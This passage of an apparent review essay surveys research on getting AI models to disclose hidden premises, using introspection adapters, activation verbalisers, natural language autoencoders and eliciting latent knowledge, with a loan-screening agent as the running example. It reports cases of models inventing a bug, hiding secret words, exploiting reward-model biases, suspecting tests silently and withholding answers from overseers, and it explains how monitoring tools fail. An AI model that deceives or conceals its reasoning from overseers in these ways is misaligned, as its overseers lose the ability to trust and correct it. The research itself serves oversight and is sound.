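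The choice of training examples also affects the reports. Adding many harmless variants cut the rate at which an adapter correctly reported certain harmful behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the training biased it towards reporting harmless ones. Shenoy and colleagues had better results with direct questions. An adapter trained on yes-or-no questions was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a particular behaviour, but this again requires someone to suspect the behaviour first.

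The loan agent's premise may have been in the model before any variants were made. To simulate this, the researchers started from two models that already had a hidden behaviour and never trained the adapter to report it. The adapter mentioned the behaviour in 8% and 10% of its answers for the two models, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter. Without the adapter, the models never mentioned it. An adapter may therefore be worse at reporting a premise shared by every copy it was trained on.

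### Changes that nobody implanted

In Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, the changes to be reported are ones that the person who trained the model may not have intended. A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer service, for example, may weaken its refusals by accident. The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public library of models, and gave each one harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 for the fullest compliance. The correct report for a category came from the difference between two averages:

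shift = fine-tuned model's average score − original model's average score

A positive shift means the model has become riskier. The researchers trained two adapters to report these shifts, an ordinary one and a new type that processes the original model's activations and the changes made by fine-tuning separately. They compared both with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the shift directly from the activations. The table shows how often each method correctly chose between "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier". The constant guess is the most common answer in the training set.

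| Test | Original model | Constant guess | Probe | Ordinary adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| | Gemma3-12B | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| | Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
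| | Gemma3-12B | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The last two rows are closest to a real audit. In both, the ordinary adapter did worse than the constant guess, while the new adapter beat the guess by eight points on Qwen and by less than one on Gemma. On a measure that gives the rarer answers equal weight, the new adapter scored 43.5 against the guess's 21.7 on Qwen, but only 26.3 against 22.5 on Gemma.

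Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results do not show a clear practical advantage over a probe. But an adapter can describe in words how the model's behaviour changed, which a probe cannot do. A judge model scored these descriptions much higher than those from the same models without an adapter, though the adapters' descriptions were weaker for categories absent from training. The study does not test whether an adapter can also describe what led to a change.

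### Counterfactual reflection training

In all of these studies, researchers try to make a model's reports fit what it already does. Training a model to state a principle can also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately changed a model's behavior this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

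Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks, interrupted each one at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the reply, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then fine-tuned the model to give that reply without seeing the principles. They trained it only on the reply, not on the task itself.

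The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of a software agent that had failed to find a bug and secretly created one. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, the model's average fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to win a bigger fee. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it more often refused the order and told the user about it.

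After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" were more active in the J-space, the set of activations the model can put into words, even before the model wrote anything. When Gurnee and colleagues removed 176 such words from the activations, the score on the first test rose from 0.07 back to 0.22. Removing the same words from the original model made no difference. On the deception test, removing 63 words undid only part of the improvement.

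The model learned to state certain principles when asked and then used them when nobody asked. This is useful for making models more honest. But the replies described what the model ought to consider, not what it had been thinking when the researchers interrupted it. The training brought its actual thinking closer to those descriptions.

### Revealing a premise or installing one

Suppose the agent rejected applicant A because it counts the word "seasonal" against any applicant. The developer wrongly believes the premise was about winter income and trains the agent to say so. The agent may then start rejecting people because their income stops in winter. Its explanation would be true of its new decisions but false about its decision on A. Or the agent may cite winter income while still counting the word against applicants.

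She can tell these apart by retesting a file the agent rejected before training, that of a permanent worker who lists "seasonal cooking" as a hobby. If the agent now approves the file, the training has changed its premise. If it still rejects the file while talking about winter, it has only learned what to say. The training would not have revealed the original premise in either case.

A developer who wants to reveal a premise should keep her guess about it out of the training examples. She can train the agent to report other premises that she has established, then ask it an open question about seasonal work. Plunkett and colleagues took this approach, testing their models on characters who had not appeared in the training on reports. They used choices the models made before that training to estimate how much weight the models gave each factor, so the more accurate reports described preferences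 the models already had.

Even so, training a model on reports can change its behaviour. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on a mixture of its own and Llama's explanations, about a fifth of its behaviour on the exam questions changed, even though the loss included a term that discouraged change. If explanations and decisions share the same computation, as their transfer test suggests, correcting one could easily disturb the other. And because a coupled agent describes its current behaviour, it may give an inaccurate account of a decision it made before the training.

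An adapter partly avoids this problem because the developer can detach it. The agent that screens applicants keeps its original weights, and the adapter is attached only when someone wants a report, so it cannot install a premise in the agent's decisions. But it can still add premises to the report that the agent does not hold, as the false reports of familiar habits show.

There is some evidence that adapters mostly bring out information already in the model. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed list of numbers at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports in a smaller model. Because every variant gets the same list, the descriptions of their different habits must come from the variants themselves. The list might put the model into a state in which it talks about itself, which is roughly what the researchers suggest.

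Other studies suggest that ordinary training teaches models to withhold some information about themselves that they could otherwise report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspection tests, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing a model's tendency to refuse made it better at detecting thoughts that researchers had planted in its activations. Training a model to affirm that it has internal states, instead of denying it, had a similar effect.

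But the same paper found that base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, could not tell whether a thought had been planted. Later training must therefore have created some of the ability to report, or at least connected the report to the state. Training that connection is harmless if the premise stays the same. The officer gets what she wants if the agent learns to include its existing premise about seasonal work in its explanations, but not if it learns a new premise about winter income.

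The developer should therefore save a copy of the agent before any training on reports. She can then run the same test files through both versions to see which decisions changed. Where the two versions agree, a report from the trained version could also be true of the original, and she can test it against the original's decisions. If they disagree about A, the trained version's account of seasonal work may be accurate about itself and still not explain why the bank turned A down.

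## Translating a model's internal states from outside

A developer who does not want to risk changing the loan agent can leave its weights alone and have another model, called an *activation verbaliser*, describe the agent's activations in ordinary sentences. The verbaliser is usually a modified copy of the model it describes. Nobody has to question the agent, so it has no opportunity to withhold anything, and the verbaliser might put into words a premise the agent cannot report. But the officer has to trust the verbaliser, which is also a language model and can also confabulate.

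### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers to answer any question about another model's activations. The developer runs the target model on some text, copies activations from one of its layers, and adds them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the copied one, the oracle continues with

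h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h so that activations from different layers have a similar strength. The prompt then includes a question, such as whether the text is positive.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target model had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about those instructions. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicted the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

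They then tested the oracles on models with secrets that appeared nowhere in the prompt. For example, 20 models had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle achieved these scores even though its training included no activations from fine-tuned models. On one of the three kinds of secret, though, a simple method that used no activations did better.

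The loan developer could ask an oracle whether the type of work counted against A, but her question would suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question instead of reading the activation. When the researchers trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by as much as 10 percentage points.

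### How a natural language autoencoder works

Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder or NLA, needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

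where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The verbaliser earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets. Nobody has to know what an activation means, so the researchers can train an NLA on ordinary text without labelling it.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

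For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and reconstructing from the text gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective compares two lists of numbers, not the meaning of the text, so a false sentence raises the score as much as a true one if it helps the reconstructor equally. An FVE of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true. In some early runs, the text even became garbled while the FVE went up.

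To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving far from that style. They also checked for a private code between the two copies by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. These precautions help keep the descriptions readable, but they don't make them any more likely to be true.

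### What NLAs have brought to light

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One such reply was in Russian, to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the model had read the word "vodka", and replacing it with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not really an English speaker.

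Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found examples, so an NLA had helped them trace a hidden assumption to its source. The faulty data explain the behaviour well, but the assumption itself remains unclear. The model may have concluded that the user was Russian, or it may only have learned that certain English phrasings come before Russian replies.

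NLAs also suggest that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. Signs of this suspicion appeared in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and less than 1% in real conversations. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they shifted Claude's activations towards those of a model that had been told it was in a test.

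In one test, however, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Claude's own text did. An NLA takes a lot of compute to run because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so the researchers had read only 50 positions in replies thousands of tokens long. An agent may therefore have been responding to seasonal work even if an overseer finds nothing about it in a sample of descriptions.

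The researchers edited the descriptions to test whether they were connected to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. When this change was strong enough, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

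"Mouse" was in the edited text, so the push might have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model could see from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and pushed the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. The original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, though, and did not recur when they ran the prompt through Anthropic's public service.

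Finally, they tested whether NLAs help in a full investigation of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of a reward model. An introspection adapter could list some of the habits of a similar model but never stated their common aim. An AI investigator had to find the aim behind the Haiku model's habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. The NLA did not help it find significantly more of the individual habits.

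So the NLA was better at supplying what the adapter had missed. In the loan case, that would be the premise about winter income, not the list of fruit pickers and ski instructors. But most of the investigations failed. The target had also learned about the biases from documents that described them in plain English, and a loan agent trained only on examples would not have had such descriptions.

### Reading the activations or guessing

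*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares two older kinds of verbaliser with a simple alternative, in which the same model is given the original text and the question but no activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency, and the table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
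|---|---|---|
| Trained verbaliser | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained verbaliser | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Reading activations gave no overall advantage, so success on such questions does not show that a verbaliser has found anything beyond the text. Another experiment used verbalisers that knew things the target model did not, and they often answered from their own knowledge. A verbaliser for the loan agent could do the same. If it could tell from the activations that A's debt was 41% of income and that the agent was about to reject A, it could supply a reason a banker would give. The officer would again have a premise the argument needs instead of the one the agent used.

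This criticism does not explain the results on Taboo, because neither the prompt nor general knowledge reveals the secret word. It applies more directly to the investigation of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers made the NLA from copies of the target, so the verbaliser had the same knowledge of the biases in its weights and could have drawn on it when it mentioned them. That possibility matters to an investigator asking what was active when the target gave a particular answer, but hardly to one who only wants to learn what the target knows.

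Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of blog authors, when prose was written, and the native language of people writing essays in English. Qwen answered once from the text and once from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations as it read that text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they worded the questions.

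The result is good evidence that a model's activations can contain information that the model can't access when asked for it. But the verbaliser wrote eight descriptions at each of several points in every document, so Qwen also benefited from extra processing. The test also doesn't show that Qwen's impression of an author affected anything else it wrote. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so such tests may need subtler information as models improve.

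### Invented details and blind spots

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often invent details. For instance, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims.

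These checks all concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text. Bazzani and Mossing reduced such errors by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Either way, the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it had no way to check them. The loan officer would get a more accurate description of A's file, which she can read herself, but no assurance about why its contents mattered.

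More training does not reliably fix this either. After the first 100 rounds, the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a text, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an investigator with details more useful to the reconstructor.

A verbaliser can also learn to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that were hiding a Taboo word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on models hiding that same word. A simple classifier could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but did not report it. The differences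 were smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the word.

Presumably the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was in the background throughout training and the correct answers rarely included it. If so, an oracle trained on the loan agent might overlook whatever the agent assumes in every case, such as stable interest rates.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the trouble lies in the training objective itself. They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation appears with apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second, which is about what the activation does, could be false without lowering the score.

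In the loan case, the description might be "seasonal work; the model expects the applicant's income to stop in winter". If someone changed the second half to "the model suspects the applicant of overstating earnings", the score would fall only if the new wording moved the reconstruction further from the original activation. The score does not directly measure whether the description is true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar idea on one publicly released NLA. The test used the NLA's reconstructor to turn two descriptions into vectors, then chose the description whose vector was closer to the real activation. It chose the right description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the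 time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than guessing.

The experiment is small, and Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's own description as true, although it may have contained errors too. But the altered claims were about the conversation, and such claims should be the easiest to get right. The experiment did not test claims about the model's reasons.

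Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses, even when the reconstruction is good, and confirming them by other methods, as they did with the faulty training data. Their editing experiments also give some evidence that a description's wording matters to what the model does. Šekrst and Geld accept this but think the experiments don't settle what kind of state the researchers changed. Pushing the activations towards "even numbers are penalised" might act like a new instruction instead of altering a belief. Similarly, the supposed suspicion of being tested might only be a response to artificial-looking prompts.

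Šekrst and Geld add that confirmation is hardest to get where people most want it, as with a model's hidden aims. The loan developer is in a better position, because if a description mentions winter income, she can check how the agent treats a seasonal worker whose salary is spread over the whole year. They suggest reporting the two parts of a description separately and marking the second as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervening on the model, which would at least show the officer which part is untested.

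### Active states and standing premises

*Would this change your answer?* tested whether verbalisers help predict what a model would do if its input were different. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

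*Would this change your answer?* collected many such cases, along with changes that made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which changes mattered, either from the conversation alone or with help from an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the input and the behaviour, but the NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

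Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They repeated the method of marking answers with black squares and asked whether an NLA's descriptions could reveal which of Qwen's mistakes came from a misleading square. Neither longer training nor a better verbaliser improved the results after the first 100 rounds. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

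Standing premises are particularly difficult to translate because an activation shows only what is active at one point in one run. Suppose the verbaliser describes an early activation as "seasonal work" and a later one as "unreliable applicant". The standing premise is what leads the agent from the first to the second, and it may not appear in either description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs cannot reveal the algorithms a model implements.

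Even in the language-switching case, the NLA showed only that the model was representing Russian. The model's tendency to infer a foreign speaker from ordinary English was a standing premise, which the researchers explained by examining the training data.

Bazzani and Mossing used an NLA to describe Qwen's activations just before it answered mathematics problems. Some descriptions mentioned techniques such as Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. Their judge checked whether the technique was a plausible way to reach the answer, but a plausible method may not be the one the model used, as with carrying the 1.

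Comparing two versions of a model comes somewhat closer to revealing a lasting disposition. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same input, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had an NLA describe the difference. With Taboo models, the descriptions usually revealed the secret word. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on what the user asks.

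The loan developer could use this to separate the standing premise from the factor. At tokens before A's file, the agent has not yet read anything about A, so if "seasonal" appears in the difference there, it must reflect a change that fine-tuning made to the weights. A single word would still not tell her whether the premise concerns winter income or dishonest applicants. She would also need a version of the agent from before it acquired the premise. If the agent learned the premise in its original training, before the bank's fine-tuning, both versions will share it and the subtraction will largely cancel it out.

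## Whether every hidden premise could be brought out

Every method for finding hidden premises misses some. Better tools may find more, but there are also general arguments that no tool could find them all. Writing out the premises of four such arguments makes it easier to see how much each one proves.

### A regress of assumptions

1. A report conveys a premise only to someone who shares certain assumptions that the report does not state.
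2. A longer report can state those assumptions, but it relies on further ones.
3. Every report ends somewhere.
4. So every report leaves some premise unstated.

Searle (2012), in *Literal meaning*, supports the first step by arguing that even the literal meaning of a sentence generally applies only relative to background assumptions. In one of his examples, a diner who orders a steak with fried potatoes assumes, without saying so, that it will not arrive encased in concrete. She could never finish listing the misunderstandings she is ruling out. The loan agent's memo also depends on background assumptions. "Debt is 41% of income" may mean income before or after tax, and the officer will probably assume whichever her bank normally uses.

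Relying on a tool that reports on the agent requires further assumptions. If an activation verbaliser writes "seasonal work", the officer has to assume that it learned in training to use the phrase as she does. She could ask for a report on the verbaliser, but she would have to make the same kind of assumption about the wording of that report. This regress resembles the one in Carroll's dialogue, except that it concerns what the sentences mean, not the step from premises to conclusion.

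The argument seems sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks. Even if every report omits some premise, there may be no premise that every report must omit. Similarly, every finite list of whole numbers leaves some number out, but any given number can be included in some list. For example, if the officer asks whether the 41% is before tax, the agent can tell her.

She also needs only the premises that the agent's recommendation depended on and that could change what she does. The recommendation depends on the assumption that A exists, but learning of it wouldn't change what she does, because no officer would dispute it. She might be alarmed to learn that the agent thinks A's employer is about to close, but the recommendation didn't depend on that belief if the agent would have rejected A anyway.

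*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies a similar standard to an imagined AI that guards a diamond. If the AI honestly answers that its plan would end with the diamond gone, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would happen or understanding anything else about the AI's "mental state".

If only relevant premises have to be disclosed, full disclosure is no longer an endless task, but somebody has to decide which premises are relevant. If the agent decides, it relies on another standing premise. It may leave out its assumption about stable interest rates for the same reason that the diner doesn't mention concrete. Adding "nothing else affected this decision" would not show that the disclosure is complete, because the overseer would have to check that claim too.

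The standard also depends on what she is approving. A premise about ski instructors doesn't matter to a fruit picker's application, but it does matter if the bank is deciding whether to let the agent screen next year's applicants.

### The size of a report

1. A report of 1,000 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries at most 1,000 × log₂(100,000) bits, or about 16,600.
2. A billion weights of 16 bits each hold 16 billion bits.
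3. A report cannot convey more information than it carries.
4. So the report leaves out nearly everything in the weights.

The weights can hold about a million times as much information as the report, which would need more than 960 million tokens to match them. The gap is probably larger, since most sequences of tokens are not sensible English and many models have far more than a billion weights. But 16 billion bits is the most the weights could hold, and they may contain much less information if they are redundant.

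This rules out a complete description of the agent, but the officer didn't ask for one. Most of what a language model has learned, such as how to conjugate French verbs, plays little or no part in A's case. The officer also brings knowledge of her own. "Her income stops in winter" can be short because she already knows what income and winter are. If she and the agent shared a numbered list of a million possible premises, picking one would take 20 bits, only slightly more than one token carries, so 1,000 tokens could identify about 830 premises.

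A developer could test how many premises are needed to explain one decision by keeping the factors in the agent's report fixed, changing everything else in A's file to other realistic values, and counting how often the recommendation changes. If it changes in only 10 of 1,000 altered files, the report includes nearly everything in the file that mattered, whereas 300 changes would mean that it leaves out a lot. This test would miss assumptions that are the same for every file.

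The evidence so far is mixed. Deleting one sentence can reverse a loan decision, and the small set of activations that Claude can put into words has a large effect on its reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues think language models may do some of their thinking in ways that "may not have short explanations".

A short explanation may also be hard to find. In 2022, Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a competition for ways to get a model to report what it knows. Its *ELK prize results* considers whether a tool could answer each question by reading a small, fixed set of activations. However, a model might keep a list of claims in some internal language, with the position of each claim depending on what the model noticed first. A few activations could then be enough to answer each question, but nobody would know in advance which ones.

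Choosing what to put in a short explanation is difficult too. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation with limited room would have to include a model's scheming, even if the scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, while leaving out everything else that doesn't affect performance. An explanation whose contents were chosen by how much they improved the model's results could easily miss the scheming.

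The size argument remains a serious problem for decisions that depend on thousands of small influences. Suppose 10,000 details of A's file each slightly affect the agent's decision, and the 20 largest account for only 5% of the total effect. Any short list of details would then be misleading. The agent could truthfully write that A's file resembles those of people who defaulted, but that would give the officer little to dispute.

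### No answer key

Christiano and colleagues use the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in a camera feed and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would still look perfect, but the predictor must in some sense represent the trick to predict the video so accurately.

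The developers therefore train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's state and puts it in human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

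1. Training favours one reporter over another by scoring their answers.
2. The developers can score an answer only if they can check it.
3. Whenever they can check an answer, the direct translator and the human simulator agree.
4. So training on scored answers cannot guarantee a reporter that says what the model knows.

If the developers sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator will even score better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

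Christiano and colleagues proposed one remedy after another and tried to imagine a model that would defeat each. The competition brought in 197 more proposals. The table gives some of the main ideas and an objection to each.

| Remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened | The reporter learns to check for every trick a person could think of, and misses tricks that rely on physics nobody understands |
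| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding first | Training may give the predictor knowledge more cheaply than assisted science can give it to people |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not |
| Reward answers that help another AI with its task | The reporter hides useful information in its choice of words, or in answers nobody can check |
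| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal states are similar | Adding the equivalent of "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning |

Another idea was to penalise reporters that wait until the predictor has worked out the final video, since a human simulator needs to know what people will see. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. The human simulator can therefore answer before the direct translator can.

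These objections show only that a remedy could fail for some conceivable model, not that it would fail for a typical one. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the model, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center no longer pursues most of the many approaches covered in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It has since tried to find the "reason" for particular correlations in a model's output and use it to locate what the model represents.

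*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives the argument a more exact form. It uses diagrams that show which facts can affect an agent's training score. In its example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have no record of sunshine, so the true amount cannot affect the score, although the AI may be able to infer it. The paper proves that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof does not rule out methods that usually work or methods that examine the model's internals.

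Researchers who examine a model's internals may find it hard to tell what they have found. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as a representation of truth would. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features can also pass this test. In the paper's experiments, such methods picked out the most prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge.

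In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including training on easy questions in the hope that honesty carries over to hard ones. One set of tests used political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods did well at identifying the leaning but poorly at identifying which statements were true. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining methods only partly helped. These experiments used fairly small models, but the loan developer has a similar worry, which is that the reason banks usually give for a rejection may be more prominent in the agent's activations than the reason the agent used.

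A newer proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to train a model on judgements from overseers of varying quality, tell it how good each overseer is, and then, in use, ask it to answer as if an ideal overseer were judging. The Alignment Research Center considered a related idea in 2022 and objected that a model might learn which answers go with each grade of overseer, in which case its answers for a grade that never occurred in training could be unreliable. Only experiments can show whether real models behave this way. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) presents models built for testing such methods, which withhold an answer when the overseer appears not to know it and resist attempts to elicit it.

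There is a better reply for questions about the agent's own decisions, because developers can test many of the answers. The SmartVault's owner asks about the world, and in the hard cases she cannot check the answer. The loan developer can ask whether A would have been approved without the sentence about seasonal work, then delete the sentence and see whether A is approved. A reporter that told her what the officer would believe would cite the debt ratio and be marked wrong. The third step of the argument is therefore false for many questions about which factors affected a decision, which is why researchers have been able to train models on measured answers about themselves.

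However, a reporter could also learn to predict what the developer's tests would show. This would be another human simulator, but of a better-informed human. It would report correctly on seasonal work, but might still say nothing accurate about interest rates, or about why seasonal work counts against A, if her tests did not cover those questions. Training might well produce an honest reporter instead, which might do better on those questions, but the developer could not tell from her scores which one she had.

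### No shared words

1. An agent may rely on concepts that no person has.
2. A report in words conveys a premise only if the overseer has its concepts or can build them from concepts she has.
3. She cannot build some of the agent's concepts in this way.
4. So the agent cannot convey some of its premises to her in words.

Christiano and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AI could predict events from atoms, or from "alien principles about memes and sociology" that never mention individual people. They are more worried about differences between the AI's thinking and ours that are too messy to describe this simply.

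It is unclear how often models' concepts differ from ours. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

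Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and settling on one. The researchers compared the activations along the chosen continuation with those along worse ones. They then looked for the simplest direction that was more strongly present at each step of the chosen continuation, meaning the one that used the fewest activations.

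The search produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered twice. They first checked whether each concept could help another player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

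One surviving concept involves an odd bishop move. A grandmaster put the bishop straight on a good central square. AlphaZero instead attacks with it first, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The sacrifice would lose if Black had not advanced the pawn.

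Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching study. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
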